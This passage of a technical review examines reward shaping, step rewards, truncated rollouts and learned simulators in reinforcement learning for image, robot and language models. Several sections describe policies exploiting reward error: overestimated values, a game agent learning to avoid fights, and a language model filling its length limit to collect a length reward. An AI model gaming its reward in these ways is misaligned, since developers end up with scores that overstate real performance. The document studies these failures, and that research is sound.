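ReFL with decoding ran out of memory on full videos of 81 frames, so Mi and colleagues had to limit it to the first frame. Each training step still took 72 seconds, compared with 51 seconds for the latent method on all 81 frames, though the latent method used more memory (67 gigabytes instead of 55). In text-to-video tests at the lower resolution, an automatic measure of movement in the videos rose from 22 to 68, and a measure of correct human anatomy rose from 84.2 to 94.7. Thirty people compared videos for 25 prompts and preferred the latent method to each of three alternatives. One of these was first-frame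 ReFL, but it used PickScore as its reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the decoder.

The main risk is that fine-tuning changes the generator after the reward model has learned how noisy latents relate to finished videos, so a latent that once led to good motion may lead to something else. When Mi and colleagues trained only on the first third of denoising, the share of videos that the same reward model rated acceptable fell from 89% to 85% on their own 100-video test set, and it fell slightly on two public benchmarks. Training on all stages raised it to 92% on their own test set. With so few videos, the drop there could be chance, but we would expect a drop if gains in early scores were lost by the end of denoising. The reward model is also built from the generator it trains, so it may miss the generator's faults, and it never checks the pixels that users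 see.

*CRAFT* adds scores that are even further from the finished picture. Alongside a preview, it scores the network's attention, which determines the parts of the reference picture that the model draws on, and rewards the model when that attention falls on the right subject. The team chose the denoising step and the network blocks by checking where attention matched the generated subject before any training, but training could change that match. The preview is less risky here because the generator, FLUX.2-klein, needs only four steps to finish a picture.

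## Image reinforcement learning with step rewards and shorter sampling

Unlike backpropagation, reinforcement learning works with any scoring rule that returns a number, such as a program that counts the clocks in a picture. Flow-GRPO, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), applies GRPO to flow-matching image models. For each prompt, the program:

1. generates a group of pictures, usually 24;
2. scores the finished pictures;
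3. converts each score Rᵢ into an advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, using the group's own mean and standard deviation;
4. makes every denoising step of the pictures with positive advantages more likely, and every step of those with negative advantages less likely.

If four pictures score 5, 6, 6 and 7, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

Reinforcement learning changes how likely each sampling step is, so each step needs a probability, but a flow model's usual sampler is deterministic. Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise at each step during training. It also trains on pictures made in 10 steps, while the standard evaluation uses 40 deterministic steps. If users receive the 40-step version, even a finished training picture is only an estimate of what they receive.

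### Rewarding each step's gain

Flow-GRPO gives the same credit to every step in generating a picture. If an early step gives a car the wrong colour, a later step corrects it, and the finished picture scores well, training reinforces both steps. Training eventually discourages the early mistake, because making it lowers the score on average, but this takes many samples.

Later methods try to learn faster by estimating how much each step contributed. In Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, Savani and colleagues make and score a preview at every step. They reward the gain, which is the score after a step minus the score before it, because maximizing the scores directly would favour high-scoring previews over a high-scoring finished picture.

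Suppose the preview from pure noise scores 4, the next two previews score 7 and 6, and the finished picture scores 9. The gains are +3, −1 and +3, and the middle scores cancel when they are added:

(7 − 4) + (6 − 7) + (9 − 6) = 9 − 4 = 5

A picture's gains form a telescoping sum, so they add up to its final score minus its starting score. All pictures in a group start from the same noise and share the same starting score, so the picture with the largest total gain has the best final score. A misleadingly high preview can't raise the total, because it lowers the next gain by as much as it raised the current one.

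### What the shaping theorem protects

A theorem from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, covers rewards of this kind. Let the potential Φ be any function that gives each state a number, and let γ be the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. A developer can add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ without changing which policies are best. If later rewards count in full (γ = 1), there are two more conditions. Every policy must eventually reach an end state that gives no further reward, and Φ must be zero there. Ng and colleagues also show that other kinds of added reward can change the best policy, unless the developer knows more about the problem.

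Klassen's (2016) slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example of such a failure. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. A potential-based reward would have cancelled the gain when the cyclist rode back.

Rewarding each step with the gain in the preview's score fits the theorem if an unfinished picture's potential is its preview's score and a finished picture's potential is zero. The original reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is the finished picture's score. Adding F makes the reward at every step equal to the gain in score. The potential changes as training changes the network, but the scores stay fixed within each update. The course notes *Reward Shaping* also credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending the result to potentials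 that vary over time.

However, the theorem is about policies that maximize the sum of all rewards from each state onwards, and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO credits each step only with its own gain. From a given state, the score before the step is a fixed number. The step with the largest gain is therefore the one that leads to the highest-scoring next preview, which is the aim that Savani and colleagues wanted to avoid. Two possible first steps from the same state show the difference:

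| First step | Score before | Next preview | Finished picture | Own gain | Own and later gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 6 | +4 | +2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 9 | +1 | +5 |

Step B leads to the better picture, but training each step only on its own gain favours A. The sum of the gains still telescopes, but the drop from 8 to 6 counts against the step after A, which may not have caused it. In the theorem's terms, a learner that ignores later rewards has γ = 0. The only permitted addition to the reward is then −Φ(s), which is the same whichever step the learner takes.

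Subtracting the earlier score is still useful because GRPO compares different pictures at the same step. If one picture's preview score stays at 8 while another's rises from 3 to 6, the second picture's step helped more, even though its score is still lower. Comparing gains instead of scores removes the effect of different starting scores, which makes the updates less noisy.

Crediting each step with its own gain and all later gains would restore the theorem's guarantee. Those gains add up to the finished picture's score minus the score of the preview made before the step. The preview's score then serves only as a baseline, and even a very inaccurate baseline can't change which step is best on average.

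Savani and colleagues tried crediting earlier steps for later gains, with a discount of 0.95, and found no significant improvement. But their step numbers count down to zero, and the formula in their paper sums the gains at higher step numbers, which come earlier in generation. If their code does the same, the test does not show whether crediting later gains helps.

### The submodularity assumption

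Savani and colleagues credit each step only with its immediate gain. To justify this, they cite Kveton and colleagues (2025), who show that the approach can learn a nearly optimal policy if the reward is monotone and submodular. A reward is monotone if no step lowers the score, and submodular if the same action gains less when more progress has already been made.

These conditions rule out cases like B. If an action gains 4 points late in the process, it would have gained at least 4 at the start, so a learner that always takes the largest immediate gain would have found it.

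Savani and colleagues did not verify that their reward models satisfy the assumption. They point out that the gains shrink on average as generation proceeds, but submodularity is stronger because it restricts the gains from every state. Their preview scores also sometimes fall from one step to the next, which cannot happen with a monotone reward. If the assumption held, ignoring later gains would be nearly harmless, but there is little evidence that it holds here.

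In practice, however, the method needed only a third to a half as many training rounds as Flow-GRPO to reach the same reward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With PickScore, generating the pictures for a round took 24 seconds instead of 14, but training converged faster overall. The method also reached higher final rewards in three of four settings.

The improvement also carried over to a different scoring rule, GenEval, but only with guidance, a common technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. With guidance, the finished pictures scored 0.71 after training on PickScore, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. Without it, both methods scored 0.60. A longer run trained directly on GenEval reached 0.87. Savani and colleagues compare this with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO, but Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, report 0.95 for it, so the longer run doesn't show that step rewards lead to a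 better final result.

There was no visible harm, perhaps partly because the previews were fairly accurate. Savani and colleagues made each one with five more denoising steps instead of a single jump.

### Completing the picture before scoring it

*DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also rewards each step for its own gain, but it scores each intermediate state by running the remaining steps with the deterministic sampler and scoring the completed picture.

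Ignoring later gains is now much safer because the next score is for the complete picture the sampler would produce if it added no more noise. Later gains can therefore come only from later random noise, which the deterministic sampler used to serve users does not add. The completed picture is still an estimate, since it uses the 10-step schedule, but it is no longer a blurry average.

Deng and colleagues also tested a version that uses the next completed picture's score as the reward, without subtracting the previous score. It beat Flow-GRPO too, which fits the argument that the subtraction doesn't change which step is best from a given state.

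Completing every state of a picture generated in 10 steps takes up to 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 extra runs of the network. Twenty rounds of training took 19 GPU-hours with full completion, 13 with two-step completion and 11 with one-step completion. One-step completion did worse than Flow-GRPO, which scores only the finished picture. Two-step completion did better than one-step, and full completion did best, even with equal training time.

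This test is good evidence that inaccurate step scores can be worse than none, because it varied only how the program completed the pictures. The evidence from Savani and colleagues is less consistent. They write that previews made with one to three steps were noisy and weakened training, but also report that two, five and eight steps led to similar results.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each method trained a separate model for each task, and the scores are for pictures sampled deterministically in 40 steps. The original model scored 4.07 on DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality that neither method used in training.

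| Task and scoring rule | Before training | Flow-GRPO | DenseGRPO | DeQA, Flow-GRPO | DeQA, DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and their arrangement (GenEval) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 4.01 | 3.83 |
| Legible text (accuracy) | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Human preference (PickScore) | 21.72 | 23.31 | 24.64 | 4.22 | 4.06 |

DenseGRPO scored higher on the task each time but produced lower-quality images. The task scores come from images generated as they would be for users, so the gains are not confined to the estimates. Reward error better explains the lower quality, because GenEval and the text reward hardly measure image quality. Deng and colleagues suggest that more precise step rewards also make it easier to overfit to the reward model.

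Steps can also be credited with later gains when the scores come from completed pictures. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* at what they call turning points, where the score changes direction to match its overall trend. If the scores run 5, 4, 5, 8, the second step, from 4 to 5, is a turning point, and its reward is 8 − 4 = 4 instead of its own gain of 1.

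PickScore reached 24.7 with this method and 24.0 in the team's own run of Flow-GRPO. With a stricter definition of turning points, the method also had slightly higher DeQA scores than Flow-GRPO on all three tasks, so step rewards don't necessarily reduce image quality. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of crediting later gains from the effect of using step rewards. The theorem doesn't cover this method because whether a step receives credit for later gains depends on the final image.

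### Rewarding previews directly

Maximizing preview scores can also work when the sampler builds the finished picture from its previews. Yue and colleagues train with the four-prediction sampler described earlier, which builds each prediction from the one before. They score the second, third and fourth predictions and use each score as a reward, without subtracting the previous score.

They trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and evaluated every method with eight steps:

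| Method | PickScore | HPS | Seconds per training round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.68 | 0.280 | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.26 | 0.304 | 248 |
| DenseGRPO, four-step training | 22.09 | 0.297 | 225 |
| Yue and colleagues | 22.46 | 0.353 | 116 |

When Yue and colleagues scored only the last prediction, PickScore fell to 21.77, barely above the original model's score. Scoring the intermediate predictions therefore improved pictures sampled with more steps than were used in training. This is probably because a good prediction contributes directly to the next one, so an intermediate prediction is less likely to improve without improving the final picture. The evaluation used eight steps, which suits a method designed for few steps but doesn't show how the methods compare at 28 or 40.

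### Training with added noise

Flow-GRPO's training sampler adds two terms to the usual deterministic step, xₜ₋Δ = xₜ − Δ · v, and computes

xₜ₋Δ = xₜ − Δ · [v + (σ²/2t) · ẑ] + σ√Δ · ε

Here ẑ is the network's estimate of the noise in the picture, ε is fresh noise and σ sets its strength. The extra term inside the bracket removes some of the estimated noise to offset the fresh noise. With infinitely small steps and exact predictions, both samplers produce the same distribution of pictures, so improving one also improves the other.

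With only ten steps, the two terms don't balance exactly. Suppose the steps are evenly spaced, the network's predictions are perfect, and σ has its usual value of 0.7√(t/(1 − t)). A step from t = 0.2 to 0.1 then leaves 71% more noise variance than there should be at 0.1. In a 40-step sampler, a single step from t = 0.2 leaves an excess of only 1.4%. (Savani and colleagues print the extra term with the opposite sign, which makes the excess look larger.)

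Leftover noise can distort a reward model's scores, and Savani and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO's training pictures were visibly noisy. Their alternative sampler computes

xₜ₋Δ = (1 − t + Δ) · x̂₀ + √((t − Δ)² − σ²) · ẑ + σ · ε

The squares of the two noise weights add to (t − Δ)², which is the correct variance if the estimated noise has variance 1. This sampler substantially improved training for both Flow-GRPO and the paper's own method.

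Deng and colleagues measured the effect of the noise one step at a time. They sampled several pictures with the usual noise setting of 0.7 and compared the completed pictures' scores before and after each step. At the second-to-last step, the added noise lowered every picture's score. Since GRPO compares pictures within a group, it would still reinforce whichever of these steps lowered the score least.

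Lowering the uniform noise level to 0.5 balanced positive and negative gains better, while raising it to 0.8 made some late steps more unbalanced. To correct the imbalance, DenseGRPO chooses a separate noise level for each step before training. It raises a step's level slightly while positive and negative gains are about equally common, and lowers it otherwise. These separate levels worked better than a uniform one, although DenseGRPO beat Flow-GRPO even without them.

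Some randomness is necessary, because a group of identical pictures provides nothing to compare. Liu and colleagues found that a noise level of 0.1 slowed learning, 0.7 worked well, and much stronger noise ruined the pictures and made training fail. Tong and colleagues got better results by adding noise only to the first eight steps and leaving the last few deterministic. When they added noise only to the first four, performance dropped sharply.

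### Training with fewer steps

Liu and colleagues compared training on images generated in 40 sampling steps with training on images generated in 10, with no penalty in either case for drifting from the original model. Training with 10 steps was more than four times faster and reached the same final reward on all three tasks. Reducing the number to five did not consistently speed up training further and sometimes slowed it.

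The 10-step training pictures looked clearly worse than the 40-step ones, but the model still learned from them, and the lower quality did little harm. One possible explanation is that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the effect of any quality loss that all pictures in the group share. The differences between pictures remain, and a rough picture can still show whether there are three clocks or four.

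The GenEval score of 40-step deterministic images rose from 0.63 to 0.95, which supports this explanation. The eight-step results from Yue and colleagues suggest that improvements from 10-step training can also carry over to faster sampling.

The subtraction would not help if the shortcut changed some scores in a group more than others. For example, a rule that rewards sharpness might score leftover noise as fine detail, and training could then favour noisier pictures. GenEval and text accuracy depend mostly on features that a rough sampler preserves, so their results provide little evidence about rules that score texture.

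Savani and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO diverged every time they trained it on UnifiedReward, a large model that scores both image quality and agreement with the prompt. It also diverged after about 500 rounds on a reward that combined text accuracy with PickScore. Their method stayed stable on both rewards, so leftover noise is unlikely to be the only cause. Tong and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on text accuracy alone and reached 96% without it diverging.

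## Truncated rollouts and learned simulators

An image model finishes a picture in a fixed, fairly small number of steps, but a robot, a game-playing program or a language model may act for thousands of steps. To save time, developers often stop a rollout early and score the partial result. Some also run the rollout inside a neural network that predicts how the real environment would respond.

### What a truncated rollout leaves out

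Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, and γ for the discount factor. For a policy π, the full objective and the objective truncated to H steps are

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

J_H(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) · r_(H−1)]

The gap is J_H − J, which is minus the value of everything that happens after the cut. If no reward is larger than R_max in size, summing the geometric series gives

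|J_H − J| ≤ γ^H · R_max / (1 − γ)

If the reward per step is at most R_max and the discount is γ, the discounted return of a whole rollout is at most R_max/(1 − γ). Truncating the rollout after H steps leaves out at most a share γ^H of that maximum. With a discount of 0.99, this share is about 37% at 100 steps and falls below 1% at 459 steps. With a discount of 0.999, it is still about 90% at 100 steps.

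The missing part does no harm if it is worth the same under every policy. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where it decides everything. An agent moves along a chain of states. At each of the first H + 1 steps it can take a greedy action, which earns 1 point, or a patient action, which earns nothing. Both actions lead to the same next state, but a single greedy action triggers a penalty of M points at the end. The truncated objective in this example counts the first H + 1 rewards and stops just before the penalty. With H = 9 and M = 1,000, the totals are:

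| Policy | Truncated score | Full score |
|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | 10 | −990 |
| Always patient | 0 | 0 |

M can be any size, so the best policy for the short objective can be arbitrarily bad for the long one. This is consistent with the bound, because R_max must be at least as large as the penalty. Replanning at every step doesn't help, because the agent has already taken a greedy action by the time the penalty falls within its planning horizon.

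More samples can't correct the error introduced by stopping rollouts early. *CANVAS* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) chooses each stroke of a computer drawing by continuing the drawing from several candidate strokes and scoring the results. Finishing every drawing would take too long, so the program stops each continuation after a fixed number of strokes. The average score is an unbiased estimate of the value up to that point, so more samples only bring it closer to that value, not to the value of the finished drawing.

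### Short-horizon bias

Much of the early evidence on truncation comes from programs that tune the training of neural networks. Here the rollout is a whole training run, and the policy is a setting such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. A full run may take many thousands of updates, so researchers tuned the settings on much shorter runs.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that short runs favour learning rates that are too small. They analyzed a loss that is a quadratic function of the weights, with noisy gradients. A small case shows the mechanism. Suppose the loss is steep in one direction (curvature 1) and shallow in another (curvature 0.001), with noise of variance 1 only in the steep direction. The steep direction starts 0.5 above its minimum loss and the shallow one starts 1.0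 above. The total loss above the minimum is then:

| Learning rate | After 10 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| 1 throughout | 1.48 | 0.64 |
| 1, then 0.1 for the last 10 steps | – | 0.22 |

A small learning rate quickly damps the noise in the steep direction, so it looks better after 10 steps. But it makes hardly any progress in the shallow direction, which matters more in the long run. The best schedule keeps the rate high and lowers it at the end.

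In a version with 1,000 directions, Wu and colleagues compared schedules for both the learning rate and momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. A schedule tuned for the loss after 250 steps reached a loss of 4.25. A schedule that minimized the loss one step ahead reached 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best fixed settings. The bias occurs only with both noise and unequal curvature. When either was missing, looking one step ahead was optimal.

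The effect was also large in a small network that classified handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues tuned how fast the learning rate should fall, using runs of 100 to 20,000 steps. Tuning on 100-step runs gave a decay exponent more than 100 times too large, so the learning rate soon became far too small. After 20,000 steps, the training loss with this schedule was more than 1,000 times higher than with the one tuned on full-length runs, although the difference in classification error was smaller.

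Dividing a long run into short segments and scoring all of them doesn't solve the problem if each segment's gradient stops at its own boundary. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested this in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2019) by tuning the learning rate of Adam, a standard training algorithm, over 10,000 steps. They started close to the best rate, but with short segments, tuning moved the rate away from it and made the result worse. The sum of the segments' gradients pointed against the true gradient. This sum is biased even though the segments cover the whole run, because it omits the effect of each segment's updates on later segments.

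Longer segments reduce the bias, but their gradients can explode. Metz and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights. They combined two unbiased estimates of the gradient of this average, giving more weight to the less noisy one.

Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, found a way to keep the segments short. Evolution strategies make N copies of the weights, add a different random change to each, and favour the changes that lead to lower losses. In the ordinary truncated version, a segment's loss gives credit only to the changes made in that segment. Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES) instead keeps a running total ξᵢ of all the changes that copy i has received since the start, and multiplies it by the loss Lᵢ of the current segment:

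g = (1/Nσ²) · Σ ξᵢLᵢ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the changes. The estimate g now includes the effect of early changes on later losses, so it is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed loss. Updating the weights partway through a run still introduces some error, but small updates keep it low.

PES is still in use, for example in *Celo2* (2026), which trains a small network to replace hand-designed training algorithms. But an unbiased estimator can't make up for runs that rarely reach the later steps. Huang, Thérien and colleagues point out in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) that most methods restart every run from a fresh network and often choose the run's length at random on a logarithmic scale. With lengths between 100 and 10,000 steps, half of the runs would end before step 1,000. They save the state with the lowest loss in each run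 and start some later runs from there. This often made training unstable, so they also had the learned algorithm imitate an established one at first. The resulting algorithm beat two standard ones, AdamW and Muon, when training language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did better with 1.3 billion weights.

### A learned value for the missing part

The usual repair in reinforcement learning is to add an estimate of the reward after the cut. A second network, the value network V̂, learns to predict the total future reward from any state, and the score becomes

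r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) · r_(H−1) + γ^H · V̂(s_H)

where s_H is the state at the cut. If V̂ is wrong by at most ε, the whole score is wrong by at most γ^H · ε. With a discount of 0.99, 100 steps and rewards of up to 1, an error of 5 in V̂ adds at most 1.8 to the gap. Ignoring the tail could add 36.6.

*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) shows how much this error can worsen the final policy. Up to a constant factor, planning k steps ahead loses at most γ^k · ε/(1 − γ^k), while planning one step ahead can lose γε/(1 − γ). With a discount of 0.99 and ε = 1, these expressions come to 99 for one step, 9.5 for ten and 0.6 for 100. If V̂ equals the value of the best policy, planning one step ahead is enough. By the same argument, rewarding a denoising step only for its own gain would be safe if each preview's score equalled the best final score still attainable.

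These results assume that V̂ is accurate to within ε everywhere, but optimization can lead the policy to states where it isn't. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. These methods train a model of the environment, run short rollouts in it from recorded states, and update the value of each state from the value of the next:

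Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the predicted value of taking action a in state s, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Some states are reachable only at the last step of a rollout. Updates to other states use the predicted values of these states, but no update corrects those values. The policy then moves towards whichever of these states has the most overestimated value.

To rule out errors in the model of the environment, Sims and colleagues replaced it with the true simulator. The table gives scores for simulated walking and running robots, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance:

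| Robot and recorded data | Learned model | True simulator | True simulator, cautious values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
| Halfcheetah, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

The perfect simulator made most results worse. Existing methods subtract a penalty where the learned model is uncertain, and this penalty also discouraged the policy from reaching the overrated states. With a perfect simulator the penalty is zero, so that discouragement disappears. The last column shows results for a method that trains several value networks and uses the lowest prediction.

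In a simpler test, correcting the values of 0.4% of states restored good performance. This is a clear case of exploitation, because the predicted value grew without limit while the rewards stayed ordinary and performance collapsed.

### Rollouts inside a learned simulator

A learned simulator, or world model, accumulates error over a rollout because each prediction starts from the one before. Suppose each step adds a position error of 1 millimetre and existing errors grow by 10% per step. The total is about 16 millimetres after ten steps but more than a metre after 50. Short rollouts limit this error but rely more on the value network.

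Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, analyze this trade-off for a method called model-based policy optimization. Their performance bound has the form

J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − C

where Ĵ is the total reward in the model. C grows with the model's error and with the distance between the policy and the one that collected the data. If training raises Ĵ by more than C, the real reward must also rise. In practice the bound is so pessimistic that it always favours real data over simulated data.

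A rough calculation shows why worst-case reasoning is so strict. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount is 0.99, and the value network is wrong by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Simulating one more step reduces the weight on that error by 1%, which lowers the maximum error by 0.1 points. But if the model predicts the wrong next state, the estimate of everything after it could be wrong by up to 99 points. In the worst case, the extra step therefore helps only if the model makes such mistakes less than about once in 1,000 steps.

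Real errors usually do less harm than that. Janner and colleagues justified short rollouts from real states with measurements of how well the model generalizes, and these rollouts worked well in their experiments. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) uses 20-step rollouts to produce states that the current policy would visit, and 5-step rollouts from those states to provide the gradients, which would become too noisy over longer rollouts.

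### Better in the model than in reality

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy entirely on 1,400-step rollouts inside a learned model of a game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. After every update, the policy played 60 real games on each side of the map against a fixed opponent. On the side where winning was possible, wins repeatedly rose to about 30 out of 60 and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. A learning rate six times smaller didn't prevent these drops.

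None of the measurements inside the model tracked the collapse. The correlation between simulated reward and real wins was only 0.23. In the real games, kills and deaths fell along with wins, because the policy was learning to avoid fighting.

Some of this is reward error, since the training reward included penalties for deaths and bonuses for experience points as well as for winning. Removing the death penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates. Tower losses are better evidence of a gap between the model and the real game, because they are the same event in both. The model predicted the right number of tower losses on its training data, but 1.79 times the real number on the policy's own games.

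Kieto kept training the model on the policy's latest real games and added a penalty that kept the policy close to the version that had done best in real games. After these changes, the policy won 70.2% of 600 new games, up from 33.7%. Retraining the model accounted for 9.2 points of the improvement when everything else stayed the same. The project still used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy.

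Robot studies find a similar tendency for models to be too generous. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares predicted and actual success for four policies on three two-armed tasks, each at two levels of difficulty, with ten action sequences per combination. For the baseline world models, the fitted line was

predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

A policy that always fails would appear to succeed 8.7% of the time, while the prediction for a policy that always succeeds would be almost right. The gap therefore depends on the policy, and it comes mainly from failed grasps that the model shows as successful. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

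Other models rank policies well. In *PlayWorld* (2026), predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88. But as with image previews, a correlation across existing policies doesn't show what will happen when a policy is optimized against the model.

A more direct test is to train policies in a model before and after correcting it, then run them on a real robot. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) did this with 50 trials of each policy in each of four scenes, and the operator didn't know which policy was running. Correcting the model raised the success rate from 46.0% to 76.5% overall, and from 14% to 62% on a two-step task.

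Training in an uncorrected model can still improve a policy. In *GroundedDream* (2026), it raised success on a real robot by 8 points over the initial policy, while training in the corrected model raised it by 20. *HaWMPO* (2026) reports similar figures for LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. An earlier method for training in a world model gained 8.1 points, and a version that accounts for false predictions gained 15.0. In these two studies, errors in the model reduced the improvement by about half or more.

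The gap between predicted and actual rewards can also be small, as *Dream-MPC* (2026) found in a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. It attributes this to the program looking only a short way ahead and making a new plan after every real step, which gives errors little time to build up.

### Responses cut off at a token limit

Training usually rewards a language model only for its final answer. If a token limit stops the response before it reaches an answer, the checker normally scores it as wrong. This score is accurate if the service uses the same limit, because users also receive the unfinished response. If the service uses a higher limit, the score is too low for responses that would have gone on to reach a correct answer. Forcing the model to answer at the training limit produces a draft answer, which is a different kind of estimate.

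Training can then raise the score by shortening responses. As the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) explains, measured accuracy is the share of responses that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those responses. If 55% finish and 60% of those are right, the score is 33%. If the share that finish rises to 90% and their accuracy stays at 60%, the score rises to 54%. Users with a higher length limit may get quicker answers, but these aren't necessarily more accurate. In the Skywork run, accuracy on finished responses began to improve only after about 100 training steps.

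Shorter reasoning can also reduce accuracy on difficult problems. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes training a small reasoning model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, a quarter of its original limit. The limit cut off more than 45% of responses at first, and accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell by 4.1 points. In *PAEC* (2026), a limit of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of responses early in training and far fewer later, as the model adapted.

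One alternative is to leave unfinished responses out of the update. *DAPO* (2025) recommends this, or a penalty that increases gradually near the length limit, because a fixed penalty can punish sound reasoning just for being long. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that leaving them out had a clear benefit with a limit of 8,000 tokens, a smaller one at 16,000 and almost none at 24,000. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques for language models, found that with a high limit, many unfinished responses are just repeating themselves. Scoring those as wrong is reasonable, since more tokens would probably not produce an answer. The Skywork team found that penalizing unfinished responses saved tokens without limiting later improvement.

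Rewarding length can have the opposite effect. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) tested a reward equal to the response's length as a share of the limit, plus 1 for a correct answer. A response that fills the limit without answering scores 1. A response half that long scores 0.5 if wrong and 1.5 if right, so the model scores higher on average by filling the limit when it would answer correctly less than half the time. By step 54, the limit was cutting off 52.9% of responses, and performance had dropped sharply. This is reward error, because the rule rewards length even when the response is complete.

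A limit on the number of attempts also truncates the objective. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson et al., 2026) lets a model try again after a wrong answer and trains it to reduce the expected number of failures. The exact gradient is a sum over an unlimited number of attempts, but most runs stop after two. If every attempt has the same chance of success and contributes in the same way, the first two account for 99% of the sum when that chance is 90%, but only 19% when it is 10%. The limit therefore gives too little weight to hard problems. A third attempt made little difference for the smallest model, which by the end of training solved more than 90% of its problems within two attempts. A larger model improved more consistently on mathematics with a third attempt, though this result comes from only one run.

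## Draft answers and answer probabilities in language models

Checking only a reasoning model's final answer doesn't show which parts of the reasoning helped. To find out, a program can stop the reasoning partway, tell the model to answer at once, and score the draft answer. The draft is an estimate of the answer users receive, which the model gives after it finishes reasoning.

Draft answers are often worse than final answers because the reasoning is unfinished, but they can also be better. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. In responses with 41 to 45 blocks of reasoning, accuracy didn't rise steadily from one draft to the next and sometimes fell. A majority vote over several drafts from an earlier block was more accurate than further reasoning.

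### Rewarding progress between drafts

Meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), the method that Qu and colleagues propose, rewards each block of reasoning for how much it improves the draft. A new block starts where a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" interrupts the reasoning. If sⱼ is the chance that a draft made after block j is right, the block's progress is sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁. MRT adds this progress, with a weight α, to the usual reward for a right final answer:

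reward = R(final answer) + α · Σ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁)

Like the gains between image previews, these terms telescope, so their sum is the last draft's chance of success minus the first's.

One version of MRT trains the model to imitate its own best reasoning:

1. The model writes out its reasoning for a problem with a known answer.
2. After each block, a program inserts a message that time is up and has the model answer 20 times. The share of right answers estimates sⱼ.
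3. The program cuts the reasoning at the block with the most total progress, which is the block with the highest sⱼ.
4. It keeps the shortened reasoning if the answer that follows is right, and trains the model on it.

The other version uses GRPO. The model reasons for a random number of blocks, then half of the new rollouts answer immediately and half reason further before answering. Suppose two of the four immediate answers and three of the four later answers are right. The group's average score is 0.625, and the rollouts that continued average 0.125 above it, so training makes continuing more likely. If the immediate answers do better, training makes stopping more likely.

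Qu and colleagues tested the GRPO version on two small models that could already reason. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct, averaged over 20 attempts per problem. The last column covers five sets of mathematics problems, including the three shown.

| Starting model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, no further training | 42.8 | 36.7 | 83.0 | 54.5 |
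| GRPO on final answers | 44.5 | 39.3 | 81.5 | 55.0 |
| Penalty on length | 40.3 | 30.3 | 77.3 | 50.8 |
| MRT | 47.2 | 39.7 | 83.1 | 55.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, no further training | 28.7 | 26.0 | 69.9 | 44.9 |
| GRPO on final answers | 29.8 | 27.3 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| MRT | 30.3 | 29.3 | 72.9 | 47.1 |

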